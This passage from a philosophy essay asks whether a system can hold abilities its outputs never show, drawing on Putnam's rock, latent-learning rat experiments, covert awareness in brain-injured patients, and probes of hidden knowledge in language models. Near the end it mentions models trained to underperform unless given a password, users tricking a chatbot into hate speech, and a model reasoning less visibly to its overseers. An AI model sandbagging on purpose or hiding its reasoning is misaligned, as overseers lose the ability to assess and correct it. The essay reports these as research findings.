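Searle had expected that a tighter definition of computation would exclude the wall, but he thought this missed his main point. Being a 0 or a 1 is not a physical property like mass, so something computes only if someone interprets it that way. Chalmers agrees that people choose which program to ask about, but argues that their choice doesn't determine whether the wall's parts would change as that program requires. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) likewise grants that any scientific description requires a choice of variables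 and boundaries, but denies that this leaves computation entirely to the interpreter. This seems enough to distinguish the two boxes, since an observer's choice to ask about memory cells doesn't determine what happens when someone changes one.

### Which mappings to allow

Others have tried to exclude bad mappings more directly, often by their mechanism. *Autonomous Physical Computation* (2026) requires a physical way to write states in and read them out, and the states must survive small disturbances and change according to the program. Light writes on the striped film, but nothing in the rock reads it, whereas the part of the agent that picks a button reads the memory. Reading is hard to define, though, because almost everything in a rock affects its neighbours somehow. Dark stripes, for example, warm up faster than pale ones and so affect the stone beneath them. The definition also cannot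 require reading to affect the output. Chalmers considered a condition of that kind and saw that it would cause trouble for machines that calculate at length but always output zero, and the locked agent is like such a machine.

In *Physical Computation* (2015), Gualtiero Piccinini adds the condition that a mechanism computes only if computing is its function, which is roughly what it regularly contributes to the goals of living things. Nobody uses a rock to learn about coloured lights, so the rock doesn't compute. But suppose an accident in a scrapyard assembled an exact copy of the locked agent. The copy would have no such function either, yet it would start to earn tokens as soon as someone flipped its switch. Since the condition groups this copy with the rock, it seems to depend on how things came to exist or who uses them, rather than on what they can do.

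*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) avoids the question of inner states by measuring intelligence from outputs. Relabelling a wall's molecules doesn't make it produce independent outputs in response to different inputs, so the wall scores about zero. This answers Putnam, but the locked agent also scores about zero if pressing buttons is the only output that counts.

The remaining proposal is to allow only simple mappings, and recent work on neural networks has made it possible to test this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it if there is no limit on the mapping. One assumption is that every layer preserves all the information in the input, so the network has something like Chalmers's input memory.

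The experiments tested whether changing a network's inner states, as translated by the map, changed its answers in the way the algorithm predicted. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". With a flexible enough map, untrained language models with random weights matched the algorithm perfectly, even though they couldn't do the task. Linear maps, which are much simpler, came close to a perfect match only for a fully trained model.

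Requiring simplicity therefore helps, but Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how much to require. A strict limit on complexity could miss real structure, since some small networks appear to store information in non-linear ways, while a loose limit accepts networks that have learned nothing.

In response, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) allows that a network implements an algorithm even under a very contrived mapping, because people can use the mapping to control the network. But the paper denies that every such mapping explains what the network does, because a good explanation predicts new cases. For example, if a child can tell whether two pairs of shapes show the same relation by comparing the relations, the child should also be able to do this with pairs of arrows. A contrived mapping gives no reason to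 expect success on new cases.

This is the most useful proposal for the two boxes because it gives a reason to prefer simple maps without fixing a limit in advance. Someone who has mapped the agent's two cells during the first ten lights can use the same map for the eleventh. The map for the rock with a single strip of film needs new entries at every light, and its author has to work out what the agent would do to get them. But how well a map predicts is a matter of degree, and depends partly on which new cases people care about.

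### Parts that never move

All of these replies to Putnam rely on what a system would do in circumstances that don't occur. Bishop (2002) argues in *Counterfactuals cannot count* that, over a limited time, the actual states of every open system follow the trace of an automaton's run. Chalmers doesn't dispute that such traces are easy to find. But if only actual events can matter to a mind, a trace is all that anyone has, and these replies no longer rule out a mind in the rock.

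Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, gives the best-known argument that unused possibilities can't matter. He imagines a clockwork computer called Klara, which stores its data in a row of water troughs, each full or empty. Klara runs a program that, according to a computational theory of consciousness, produces a toothache. An engineer notes the order in which Klara visits the troughs and what it does to each, then builds a second machine, Olympia. Olympia is little more than an arm that moves along the troughs in that order, filling and emptying them as Klara did.

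So far Olympia would do the same thing whatever the troughs contained, which is too trivial to count as running the program. The engineer puts a float in each trough and chains it to its own copy of Klara. A block of wood holds each copy at the corresponding step. If a trough holds the wrong amount of water, its float moves and pulls out the block, and that copy takes over. Olympia would now match Klara whatever the troughs contained, so it runs the program. But when the troughs are as expected, the arm does all the work and every copy stands still.

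Next, someone hangs a thin piece of metal between the gears of each copy, where it touches nothing. The gears would now jam if a float pulled out the wooden block. Olympia therefore no longer runs the program, so on the computational theory the toothache must be gone. Yet everything that moves still moves as before. Maudlin thinks that a toothache depends on what is physically happening at the time, and that a piece of metal that touches nothing can't end one. He concludes that running a program can't be enough for consciousness.

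His conclusion doesn't support the claim that a rock has every structure. He rules out tricks such as counting "on the table from 12:00 to 12:01" and "on the table from 12:01 to 12:02" as two states, and he allows that the right program might still be *necessary* for a mind.

It is less clear whether the argument extends to intelligence. Maudlin admits that intelligence, unlike an itch, depends on what someone would do, so a defender could plausibly say that the metal makes Olympia less intelligent. A doctor who knows how to treat snake bites is a better doctor for it even if she never sees a case, and Olympia without working copies couldn't handle any other contents of the troughs.

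But Maudlin has a second argument, because intelligence also shows in particular acts. Olympia might be solving a problem instead of having a toothache. It would then solve the problem intelligently with the metal out of the way and stupidly with the metal in place, though it would make the same movements for the same immediate reasons. That seems absurd, but a defender needn't accept either description. The engineer could build the arm only after finding out what Klara does with this problem, so the arm repeats a solution that Klara found earlier. It solves nothing intelligently in either case, and the metal affects only what *else* Olympia can do. In its reply to Maudlin, *Conscious Computations* draws a related distinction between an algorithm and the computations that a machine actually carries out.

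The locked agent can be more or less like Olympia, depending on where its switch acts. If the switch blocks only the final command to the arm, the rest of the agent still responds to every light, and Maudlin's argument does not apply. If the switch cuts the power to everything, the agent resembles one of the frozen copies. It would then be strange to say the agent is thinking about the lights, but it would keep its general ability, like the sleeping pianist.

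### Conditionals about the inside

A structural account therefore still depends on claims about what would happen, even though it describes the inside of the box. A complete list of what the rock and the agent contain at noon, or of everything that happens in them until midnight, doesn't by itself determine which programs they run. That also depends on what each part would do if the others were different. The black-box account uses conditionals only about the system's outputs, while a structural account also includes conditionals about the system's parts, such as what would happen to the second memory cell if someone changed the first.

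These conditionals can be true of a system that never produces any output. Chalmers uses them to account for people who are blind, deaf and paralysed. He suggests moving the boundary inward, so that signals in the optic nerve count as inputs, or omitting inputs and outputs altogether. The second option works because it is still true of such a person's brain that if a given neuron were in a different state, certain others would change too.

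## Experiments on animals and people who know more than they show

Doctors can't change the state of a patient's neurons one by one to see how the others would respond. They and psychologists who study animals have had to look for easier evidence that a quiet subject knows something. Often the easiest method is to give the subject a reason to act.

### Rats with no reason to hurry

In 1929 the psychologist H. C. Blodgett ran hungry rats through a small maze once a day. One group found food at the end from the first day. Another group found no food there for six days and ate in their home cages about two hours after each run. Croake (1973) reports in *Aprendizaje sin reforzamiento*, a review of such experiments, that these rats entered as many dead ends on the seventh day as on the first. Blodgett then put food at the end, and almost at once they made nearly as few errors as the rats that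 had found food all along. He called this *latent learning*.

Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik repeated the experiment in 1930 with more rats and a maze of fourteen T-junctions. They used three groups:

| Food at the end of the maze | Errors |
|---|---|
| Every day | Fell steadily |
| Never | Fell a little |
| From day 11 | Fell a little until day 11, then dropped on day 12 to the level of the first group or below |

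The third group first found food at the end of its run on day 11, so day 12 was its first chance to use that knowledge. Rats that found food every day had needed many runs to perform as well. One meal can hardly have taught the third group which way to turn at fourteen junctions, so these rats must have learned much of the maze on their earlier, unrewarded runs.

Until then, these rats had been inactive only in that they did not head for the end box, though they did move about. Changing their input was enough to reveal what they knew. Like the case of the unlucky poker player, the experiment therefore counts against judging by past performance but not against a black-box account.

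Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt kept the maze the same and changed what the rats needed. The maze was shaped like a Y, with food at the end of the left arm and water at the end of the right. For a week, they ran rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty twice to each side every day. The only obvious reward was joining other rats in a cage after each run. Then the experimenters made some of the rats hungry and others thirsty. On the next run, the hungry rats went left more often than right and the thirsty ones did the opposite, so they had noticed where the food and water were before they needed either.

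This looks more like a capacity in Block's sense, because thirst is a condition inside the rat. But Spence and Lippitt made the rats thirsty by withholding water. If we count food and water among a rat's inputs, its policy already covers what it does when thirsty.

### What the rats had learned

Many psychologists of the time thought that an animal learns only when a reward follows what it does. Croake writes that latent learning led Clark Hull, who held a theory of this kind, to add a term for incentive. Leaving out some other factors, Hull's later theory says that

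$$E = H \times D \times K,$$

where $E$ is the strength of the tendency to act, $H$ is the strength of the habit, $D$ is the animal's drive (such as hunger) and $K$ is the incentive. If $K$ is close to zero, so is $E$, however strong the habit. Food at the end of the maze raises $K$, and the rat suddenly uses a habit that it already had.

On this theory, something must still have built up the habit in the first ten days. *Tell me why*, a paper on episodic memory, mentions that getting out of the maze was itself a small reward. In 1951 Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl let hungry rats explore a copy of Blodgett's maze with no food or water in it. After two days the rats tended to avoid the dead ends, and the experimenters suggested that escaping from a dead end had been rewarding enough. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, Latent Learning, and Cognitive Maps*, reviewed 48 introductory textbooks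 and objected to the common claims that the experiments proved reward unnecessary for learning and that behavioural theories could not explain them.

Some experiments make the escape explanation harder to believe. In 1940 C. E. Buxton put rats into a maze and took them out at various points, so that they would not associate release with any one place. He then let each hungry rat eat a few bites in the end box, where it had never found food before, and moved it to the start. The rats did well at finding their way back to the food. In 1949 Tolman and Henry Gleitman fed 25 rats equally often in two end boxes, then carried the boxes to another room and gave each rat a shock in one of them. Back in the maze, 22 of the 25 turned away from the side with the box where they had been shocked, even though none had ever received a shock after turning that way.

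Croake lists two failed attempts to repeat Blodgett's experiment. He attributes the failures to dry food instead of wet mash and, in one case, to rats that had been in other mazes. He also says that the rats in Spence and Lippitt's experiment did not change sides when the experimenters swapped hunger and thirst the next day. His explanations for the failures are plausible, but such explanations are easy to think of afterwards. The effect seems to be real, but it can easily fail to appear, so a rat that doesn't respond to a new incentive may still know the maze.

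Tolman believed that the rats formed something like a map. A map should let an animal take a shortcut. In the 1940s, he and two colleagues trained 56 rats to reach food by a winding path, then blocked it and offered new paths in many directions. The path they chose most often led close to the food. But a lamp stood behind the food, so a rat could have headed for the light without a map. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a meta-analysis, finds that the result replicates poorly and that there is little evidence for shortcuts. This weakens the case that the rats stored a map, but it doesn't undermine latent learning, which is a different result.

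A cruder kind of store would be enough for the jump on day 12. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* uses one in which the animal records, for each place $s$, how often it can expect to be in every other place $s'$ afterwards, with later visits counting for less:

$$M(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}(s_t = s') \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right], \qquad V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\,R(s').$$

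Here $\gamma$ is the discount per step, $R(s')$ is the reward at $s'$, and $V(s)$ is how much reward the animal can expect from $s$. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, and a rat at a junction can reach the end box in two steps by turning left, or in six by turning right, which first takes it into a dead end. With no food anywhere, both turns are worth 0 and the rat has no reason to prefer either. Once the end box is worth 1, left is worth 0.81 and right is worth 0.53. The rat can now choose well without having learned anything new about the maze.

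The expected visits depend on how the rat used to move around. That would help to explain why, as the same paper reports, the way experimenters arrange the earlier exploration significantly affects how rats learn once there is a reward. So the day-12 jump is good evidence that the rats had stored something useful, but not that they had stored a map. A structural account that gives more credit for a map would need other experiments.

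### A volunteer on curare

John B. Watson, who founded behaviourism, believed that thinking was largely talking to oneself with tiny movements of the throat and tongue. If that were right, someone whose muscles could not move at all should not be able to think.

In 1947 an anaesthetist named Scott Smith let his colleagues paralyse him completely with d-tubocurarine, the active ingredient of the arrow poison curare, to find out whether it dulls the mind. The drug stops nerves from moving the voluntary muscles, and some doctors thought it might work as an anaesthetic. Smith received about two and a half times the dose that stops a person breathing, and his colleagues kept him alive with artificial respiration. He answered questions with small movements until he could no longer move. After he recovered movement, he described what people had said and done around him and reported that his mind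 had been clear throughout. Smith and his co-authors published the result as *The Lack of Cerebral Effects of d-Tubocurarine*.

One subject is enough to refute the claim that all thought requires moving muscles. A follower of Watson could instead claim that thought depends on the signals the brain sends towards the muscles, which curare does not affect. But that theory would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary view that people think with their brains.

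Smith could not move or speak while the drug paralysed him, so the best evidence of what went on in his mind was the report he gave later. That report shows only that he remembered the events, and a sceptic could say that his brain had merely recorded the sounds and assembled the experience when the drug wore off. That seems far-fetched, particularly as his brain waves had stayed normal. A more practical worry is that people can be aware of something and then forget it, in which case a later report would miss it. Since the 1970s some anaesthetists have tightened a cuff around a patient's forearm before injecting the paralysing drug, so that the hand keeps working. Some patients squeeze that hand on request during surgery, and most of those who do so remember nothing about it afterwards.

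### Asking a patient to imagine tennis

Some people with severe brain injuries never recover enough movement to report anything, but their brains may still respond to speech. *Can she hear me?*, a paper about experience and suffering in such patients, describes a 2005 finding in minimally conscious patients, who show some signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. Speech activated their brains much as it did those of healthy people. But a brain can process speech without the person deciding to do anything in response.

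In *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State* (2006), Adrian Owen and colleagues tried to show that a patient in a vegetative state had made a decision. According to the medical review *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury*, the patient was a 23-year-old woman who was still in that state five months after a traumatic injury. They asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking around her home while functional MRI (fMRI) tracked changes in blood flow in her brain. In healthy people, imagining tennis activates an area that helps to plan movements, and imagining a familiar house activates areas that deal with places and routes. The woman's brain showed the same two patterns.

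Critics suggested that the word "tennis" might have set off the activity automatically. Owen and his colleagues replied that the activity lasted for about half a minute, until they told her to rest, and that hearing the word in an ordinary sentence doesn't have this effect in a healthy person. That answers most of the objection, but a later experiment answered it better. In 2010 Martin Monti and colleagues tested 54 patients, of whom five could change their brain activity on request. They asked one of the five to imagine tennis for "yes" and a familiar place for "no", then asked him six factual questions, such as whether his father's name was Alexander. He got five right, and the scanner picked up no answer to the sixth. An automatic response to the word "tennis" could not have produced the correct answers, because the questions did not contain the word.

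Doctors call this condition *cognitive motor dissociation*. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* distinguishes it from cases in which the brain processes language but shows no evidence of conscious processing.

### The patients whom the tests missed

The largest study so far is by Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*. Six centres in several countries contributed data on 353 adults, collected between 2006 and 2023. Trained staff tested each patient at the bedside with a standard scale. Within a week, the patient was also asked to do things like imagine playing tennis or opening and closing a hand, while an fMRI scanner or EEG (electrodes on the scalp) recorded the response. The table gives the number who responded to commands in the recordings:

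| Tested with | Patients with no visible response to commands | Patients with a visible response |
|---|---|---|
| fMRI only | 11 of 61 (18%) | 10 of 32 (31%) |
| EEG only | 13 of 101 (13%) | 8 of 37 (22%) |
| Both | 36 of 79 (46%) | 25 of 43 (58%) |
| **All** | **60 of 241 (25%)** | **43 of 112 (38%)** |

The overall figure of one in four includes 101 patients who showed other signs of awareness at the bedside. Among the 140 whom doctors had diagnosed as in a coma or vegetative state, the figure was one in five (28 patients).

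The right-hand column is more worrying because the recordings missed 69 of its 112 patients (62%), nearly all of whom had obeyed a command or spoken intelligibly in front of an examiner. Bodien and colleagues suggest several reasons. Imagining tennis for minutes at a time probably takes more memory and concentration than squeezing a hand once, patients fluctuate from hour to hour, and the centres chose strict analyses to avoid seeing responses that weren't there.

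A negative recording is therefore only weak evidence that a patient can't follow commands. If the tests give no false alarms but detect only 38% of patients who can follow commands, a doctor who starts with a 60% chance that a patient can do so should lower it only to about 48% after a negative result. On the same assumptions, about 65% of the 241 could covertly follow commands, rather than 25%, though I wouldn't put much weight on that estimate.

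The estimate assumes that silent patients would pass as often as visibly responsive ones. It is also sensitive to false alarms, and would fall to about 42% if 15% of patients who can't follow commands passed by accident.

Some of these responses may be false alarms. fMRI and EEG results hardly agreed on which patients were responding, with scores between 0.02 and 0.04 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Bodien and colleagues think this could come from fluctuating awareness or from the two methods measuring different things, but accidental positives would produce much the same disagreement. They also counted each patient's best performance, which makes accidental positives more likely. The share of covert responders ranged from 2% at one centre to 45% at another, though the centres used different tasks and recruited different patients. These problems don't make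 it likely that all 60 responses were accidents, and correct answers to questions are hard to attribute to chance, but they do make the figure of 25% uncertain in both directions.

### Patients who may not be trying

A test that relies on commands will also miss a patient who understands them but does not try to follow them. In 1969 the neurologist Oliver Sacks gave the drug L-dopa to patients who had hardly moved for decades after an epidemic of sleeping sickness, and many of them began to walk and talk. The drug is about the closest medical parallel to the technician who flips the locked agent's switch, because it changed something inside the patients. Even so, these patients were not inactive under all inputs. Some people with this kind of illness will catch a ball thrown to them.

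In *Stratification of Unresponsive Patients by an Independently Validated Index of Brain Complexity* (2016), Silvia Casarotto and colleagues tested a measure that needs no cooperation from the person being tested. They held a magnetic coil against the head and sent a pulse that made the neurons underneath fire, while EEG recorded how the activity spread. In someone awake, different areas respond in different ways at different times, whereas in dreamless sleep the response tends to stay local or to spread as one uniform wave.

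To put a number on this, a computer turns the recording into a grid of ones and zeros, which shows where and when the brain responded, and compresses it. The index is

$$\text{PCI} = \frac{c \log_2 L}{L\,H},$$

where $L$ is the number of entries in the grid, $c$ is the number of distinct patterns that the compression program needs to reproduce it, and $H$ corrects for how unequal the numbers of ones and zeros are. A varied response is hard to compress and scores high.

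Casarotto and colleagues set their threshold with 150 people who could say what they had experienced, either at the time or on waking. Some were awake, some asleep and some under anaesthetics. People on ketamine were especially useful because they didn't respond during the test but afterwards described vivid dreams. A threshold of 0.31 separated every conscious case from every unconscious one. Of 38 minimally conscious patients, 36 scored above it, so this measure missed far fewer people than the commands did. Nine of 43 patients in a vegetative state also scored above it.

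At the time, no later report could confirm most of those nine results, but the measure had already worked on people who were silent during the test. However, a high score is weaker evidence of *intelligence* than following a command. A dreamer scores high without doing anything clever, and the index does not show whether someone could learn which button goes with a red light.

### Is a brain signal an output?

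Monti's patient answered questions, so one could say that he had an output all along and that doctors had been watching the wrong one. As with the agent whose cable is broken, his policy matches a rock's only if we don't count the signals inside him as actions. A defender of the black-box account can therefore welcome the experiment, because its evidence was sensible answers to questions, as in any conversation. The doctors used their knowledge of the brain to decide where to look for those answers.

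The magnetic pulse is harder to describe this way, because the patient isn't doing anything with the pulse or the EEG. If calling the pulse an input and the EEG an output were enough to make this an action, a rock would also act whenever someone hit it with a hammer and recorded the echo.

Both kinds of test rely on data from people who could respond. The centres in Bodien's study had tried out their methods on groups of 5 to 16 healthy volunteers, of whom 70% to 100% produced a detectable response. Casarotto's threshold came from people who could describe their experiences. It is reasonable to extend the results to a silent patient because the patient's brain is like theirs, which is also why Putnam's scientists could trust their brain-wave test. But a severe injury can damage or rearrange the areas that a scan relies on, so the patients who most need the test have the least similar brains.

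### A system with no relatives

The threshold of 0.31 has no clear meaning for the agent in the box, whose parts might not work like a brain. The command test works better for this agent, because the signal doesn't have to resemble a human one. Suppose the agent understands a code of coloured lights, and an experimenter uses it to give twenty yes-or-no commands in random order while measuring 10,000 quantities inside the box. Each quantity has about a one in a million chance of matching all twenty commands by accident, so the experimenter should expect about 0.01 accidental matches. With only ten commands, the experimenter should expect about ten accidental matches.

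A match could still be trivial. If "yes" is a red light, a strip of film that darkens under red light will match every time. The commands therefore have to require some working out, such as "do the opposite of what you did two commands ago". The experimenter also has to choose the 10,000 quantities in advance, because a contrived enough measurement could be made to fit anything.

This method finds nothing if the agent doesn't know the code or makes no attempt to obey. The experimenter then needs to study similar agents that do act. If a factory made a hundred boxes of the same design, someone could unlock fifty, learn which memory states come before correct presses, and look for those states in the other fifty. The latent-learning experiments similarly used a group of rats that found food every day to show how well a rat that knew the maze would do.

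A locked agent that is the only one of its kind has no such group. Someone would have to work out what its parts do from how they affect one another, and could easily overlook an ability they didn't know how to recognise. Failing to find an ability would therefore be weak evidence that the agent lacked it.

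## Abilities inside language models that their outputs do not show

A language model is easier to study than the lone agent in the box. It is a neural network that receives a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Researchers who have a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusted, can run many copies, change any number inside a copy and repeat the same question. They can also calculate how probable an answer is without waiting for the model to produce it, so they can learn far more about the model's policy than anyone can learn about the box from a press counter.

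They still have to say what counts as having an ability. The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin adapt the traditional proposal that people can do whatever they would do if they tried. On their analysis, a model has an ability if there are some background conditions, such as a way of wording the question, in which it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried".

Harding and Sharadin count a model as trying to add when adding best explains its output. This doesn't assume that the model has a will. Suppose a tester asks for 23 + 34 and the model answers 57. If it is adding, its answer should change when the tester replaces 23 with 24, and should stay the same when the tester writes "plus" instead of "+". A model told to answer 57 to everything fails the first check. A model can also try to add and fail. If it answers 56, and then 57 after the tester replaces 23 with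 24, it is probably adding badly rather than doing something else.

The tester discards outputs that weren't attempts and measures how often the rest are right. This accounts well for what happens when a company trains a chatbot to refuse to write hate speech. The chatbot attempts it much less often, but when users trick it into an attempt, the result is usually as fluent as before. Similarly, a perfect filter that deletes such replies before anyone sees them stops the model from delivering hate speech but doesn't change its general ability to write it.

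The analysis has trouble with a model that never tries. Harding and Sharadin consider a chatbot whose training worked so well that no prompt would ever make it try. They concede that one would want to say the ability was gone, even though it might still be true that the chatbot would succeed if it tried. The chatbot is like the man who can't bring himself to take a red sweet. It is also a problem for their testing procedure, because the tester discards every output and has no failures to count, so the chatbot does no better than a program that prints nothing.

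They advise caution when a model rarely tries, and suggest looking at its internal states in such cases. They also mention a possible repair, which requires that some suitable action be practically available to the model, as measured by the probability of the outputs that would carry it out. This excludes the program that prints nothing, but it also excludes the locked agent. Critics of the same repair for human abilities object that "available" already assumes a little of what "able" was supposed to explain. That is less of a problem for a language model, where availability is just a probability, but that probability comes from the model's policy. Under the repaired analysis, a model therefore has no abilities beyond those its policy contains.

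### Answers that never come up

Researchers can test whether a model contains more than its outputs show. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested three models of 7 to 9 billion weights. They asked each model about 1,700 questions that are hard to guess and have one correct answer, such as who a certain person is married to. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, had another language model mark them, and added the correct answer to the list if it had not come up.

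They then gave every answer several scores and counted how often a right answer scored higher than a wrong one. Some scores use only the model's outputs, such as the probability of the answer, or the probability that the model replies "True" when someone suggests the answer. The internal score comes from a linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in one layer of the network after the model processes the question and the answer. The table shows one model's scores when the question was which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58.

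| Answer | Correct? | Probability of giving it | Probability of "True" | Internal classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs in the right order** | | **3 of 8** | **5 of 8** | **8 of 8** |

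Across the three models, the classifier's share of correctly ordered pairs was on average 40% higher than the best outside score's. The gap was 57% for Gemma, which produced the scores in the table, and 14% for Llama. In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. A random ranking would put the right answer above a hundred different wrong ones about 1% of the time.

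The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time. Choosing the answer the classifier scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%, and adding the correct answer to the list where it was missing raised it to 32.0%. Most of the possible gain therefore came from correct answers that the classifier could identify but the models almost never gave.

A defender of the black-box account can reply that the researchers asked the wrong questions. Gemma gave "True" a probability of 0.98 when given Volvo Buses as the answer, so its policy contained a sign of the right answer, although it gave BMW Group the same score. Gekhman and colleagues define hidden knowledge as knowledge beyond what any outside score shows, but they could try only a few such scores. Asking for "True" worked better than the other outside scores in every case, which suggests that a better prompt might close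 more of the gap. The comparison also favours the classifier, which was trained on about 2,000 questions, while the outside scores had no training.

I think the word "knowledge" may overstate what the bus example shows. Something inside Gemma favoured the correct answer, Volvo Buses, over BMW. The classifier ranked Volvo Buses first, but its score of 0.465 gave that answer less than an even chance of being right.

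### Small blue circles

An ability can also develop inside a model before ordinary prompts can elicit it. Park, Okawa and colleagues showed this in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024) with small models that generate images. They trained the models on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for a small blue circle, which the training pictures did not include.

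The plain request began to work after about 8,000 steps in some of the five training runs and never worked in the others. Two other methods worked in every run from about 6,000 steps. One was adding the component that stands for "blue" directly to the model's internal activity. The other was exaggerating the request. The models receive colours as amounts of red, green and blue, so the researchers could ask for (0.3, 0.3, 0.7) instead of (0.4, 0.4, 0.6).

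So for about 2,000 steps, these models could combine "small" with "blue" but didn't do so when given the plain request. Park and colleagues suspected that the part of the model that processes requests was developing more slowly. They took this part from finished models that responded to plain requests and put it into copies saved earlier in training. Plain requests then began to work at about the same point in training as the other two methods.

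Exaggerating a request only changes the input, so a black-box account can detect the circle-drawing ability as early as a structural account can. Another experiment, using photographs of celebrities, gives the structural account more support. The training photographs included no women in hats. After two million training steps, plain requests for a woman in a hat still didn't work, but changing the model's internal activity produced such pictures. Some unusual request might have produced them too, so this doesn't prove that the ability was missing from the model's policy.

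### Revealing an ability or adding one

When researchers add "blue" to a model's internal activity and it then draws a small blue circle, they may have revealed an ability or supplied it themselves. The best evidence that they revealed it in this case is that the same change did nothing useful before about 6,000 training steps. The earlier copies of the model had the same parts, so the later copies must have learned something that made the difference.

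The same question applies to Gekhman and colleagues' classifier. They trained it without the test questions, so it can't have learned from training who makes the B58. It could still have learned that some names, such as those of large carmakers, are often correct, and favoured them without using facts stored in the model.

One way to check is to train the same classifier on a network with the same architecture but random weights, which is the equivalent of the rock. This network contains no facts about carmakers, but it turns different names into different numbers, so a classifier could use those numbers to learn which names are often correct. If the classifier does as well on the random network as on the trained one, its accuracy comes from its own training. If it does much better on the trained network, the difference has to come from something the model learned. The classifier must also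 be simple, because Sutter and colleagues could find an algorithm even in untrained models when they used a flexible enough map.

A simpler check is to see how well one can predict a model's success without looking inside it. *Stop Before You Fail* (2025) used the internal state of GPT-oss-20B at the end of the question to predict whether the model would eventually solve the problem. Predictions from the internal state scored 98.0, compared with 63.4 for predictions based on which test the question came from and 55.6 for those based on how difficult the text looked. The internal signal may still partly reflect the question's difficulty, according to the paper, but these two simple measures of difficulty can't explain the result.

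Brief training, or *fine-tuning*, is harder to judge because it changes the weights. Harding and Sharadin say that, strictly speaking, it produces a new model, but they still count it as indirect evidence about the old one if it takes very little computing compared with the original training. Researchers have trained models to do badly unless the prompt contains a password, and training on a few good examples has often been enough to restore the ability without the password. In most other cases, though, nobody knows beforehand whether the model has the ability.

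Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose to measure how much a model takes from its training examples. Just before the model trains on example $i$, one notes the probability $p_i$ that it gives to the correct answer. The cost of that answer is $-\log_2 p_i$ bits, which is 1 bit if the model gives it a probability of one half and close to 0 if the model is almost certain of it. If $L$ is the finished model's average cost per answer on new questions, the *excess description length* over $n$ examples is

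$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(-\log_2 p_i - L\right).$$

Suppose two models are trained to classify French sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 1 bit per sentence, and both end at 0.1 bits. The first already encodes French grammar and only has to learn what the task is. Its loss reaches 0.1 bits after ten examples, so it has absorbed about 10 × 0.9 = 9 bits. The second starts without any French and improves steadily over 10,000 examples, absorbing about 4,500 bits. Their answers were equally bad before training, but the second model needed five hundred times as much information.

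This roughly measures the difference between the technician's visit to the locked agent and the factory's work on the rock. It also does not count memorising. A model trained on random labels does no better on new questions than it did at the start, so the excess is close to zero.

But a low number does not prove that the ability was already there. Donoway and colleagues use simple artificial models to show that a single example can remove many bits of uncertainty about a rule. For instance, if a cipher moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet, one decoded word reveals the whole cipher. Simple rules also take little information to teach. With two colours and two buttons, the rule in the box takes only two bits to state, so almost anything that can learn would pick it up quickly, even if it did not already have the rule.

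Here too, one can train a random network on the same examples and see how many more it needs than the language model. But the language model will do better on almost any task involving text, because it already has the vocabulary and grammar. A fairer comparison would be with a second model trained on plenty of text but none about the subject. If the second model needs far more examples than the first, the first had probably already learned something specific to the subject.

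Sometimes an apparently new ability is an improvement in several old ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) examines this possibility for reinforcement learning. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each step right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in a thousand tries. If training raises its success on each step to 90%, it will solve the problem about 35% of the time. To an outside observer this can look like a new skill, although the model could already do every step some of the time.

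The paper defines ability by the probability of success. A task is out of reach if this probability is practically zero, and within reach if it exceeds some fixed threshold. This definition is useful for studying what reward training can build on, since such training can't reinforce a success that never happens. But it would put answers that never come up in 1,000 tries practically out of reach, even when a classifier can identify them from the model's internal activity.

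Comparisons between models also have to allow for chance. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) cites a finding by Zhao and colleagues that models of the same size often either solve a task reliably or fail at it completely, depending on their random starting weights. The paper follows models with 14 to 410 million weights through training, with ten different starts for each size. Abilities appear suddenly, when a model learns the attention patterns needed for a task, meaning which earlier parts of the text to use.

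Other agents of the same design are unreliable evidence of what a silent agent can do. Even if most of the boxes that someone unlocks turn out to be capable, several of the locked ones may never have learned the rule, so each locked box needs its own examination.

### Turning internal activity into text

Classifiers and fine-tuning test for abilities that someone has already thought of. A tool that described a model's internal activity in ordinary language could reveal others. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic has found its model Claude Mythos 5.2 to be much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This is another reason to want such a tool, because people who read only what the model writes may miss more of how it reached an answer.

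Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built such a tool from two copies of the model under study in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy receives a list of numbers from inside the model and writes a description of it. The other tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the recovered numbers are close to the originals, so a description has to carry information about them.

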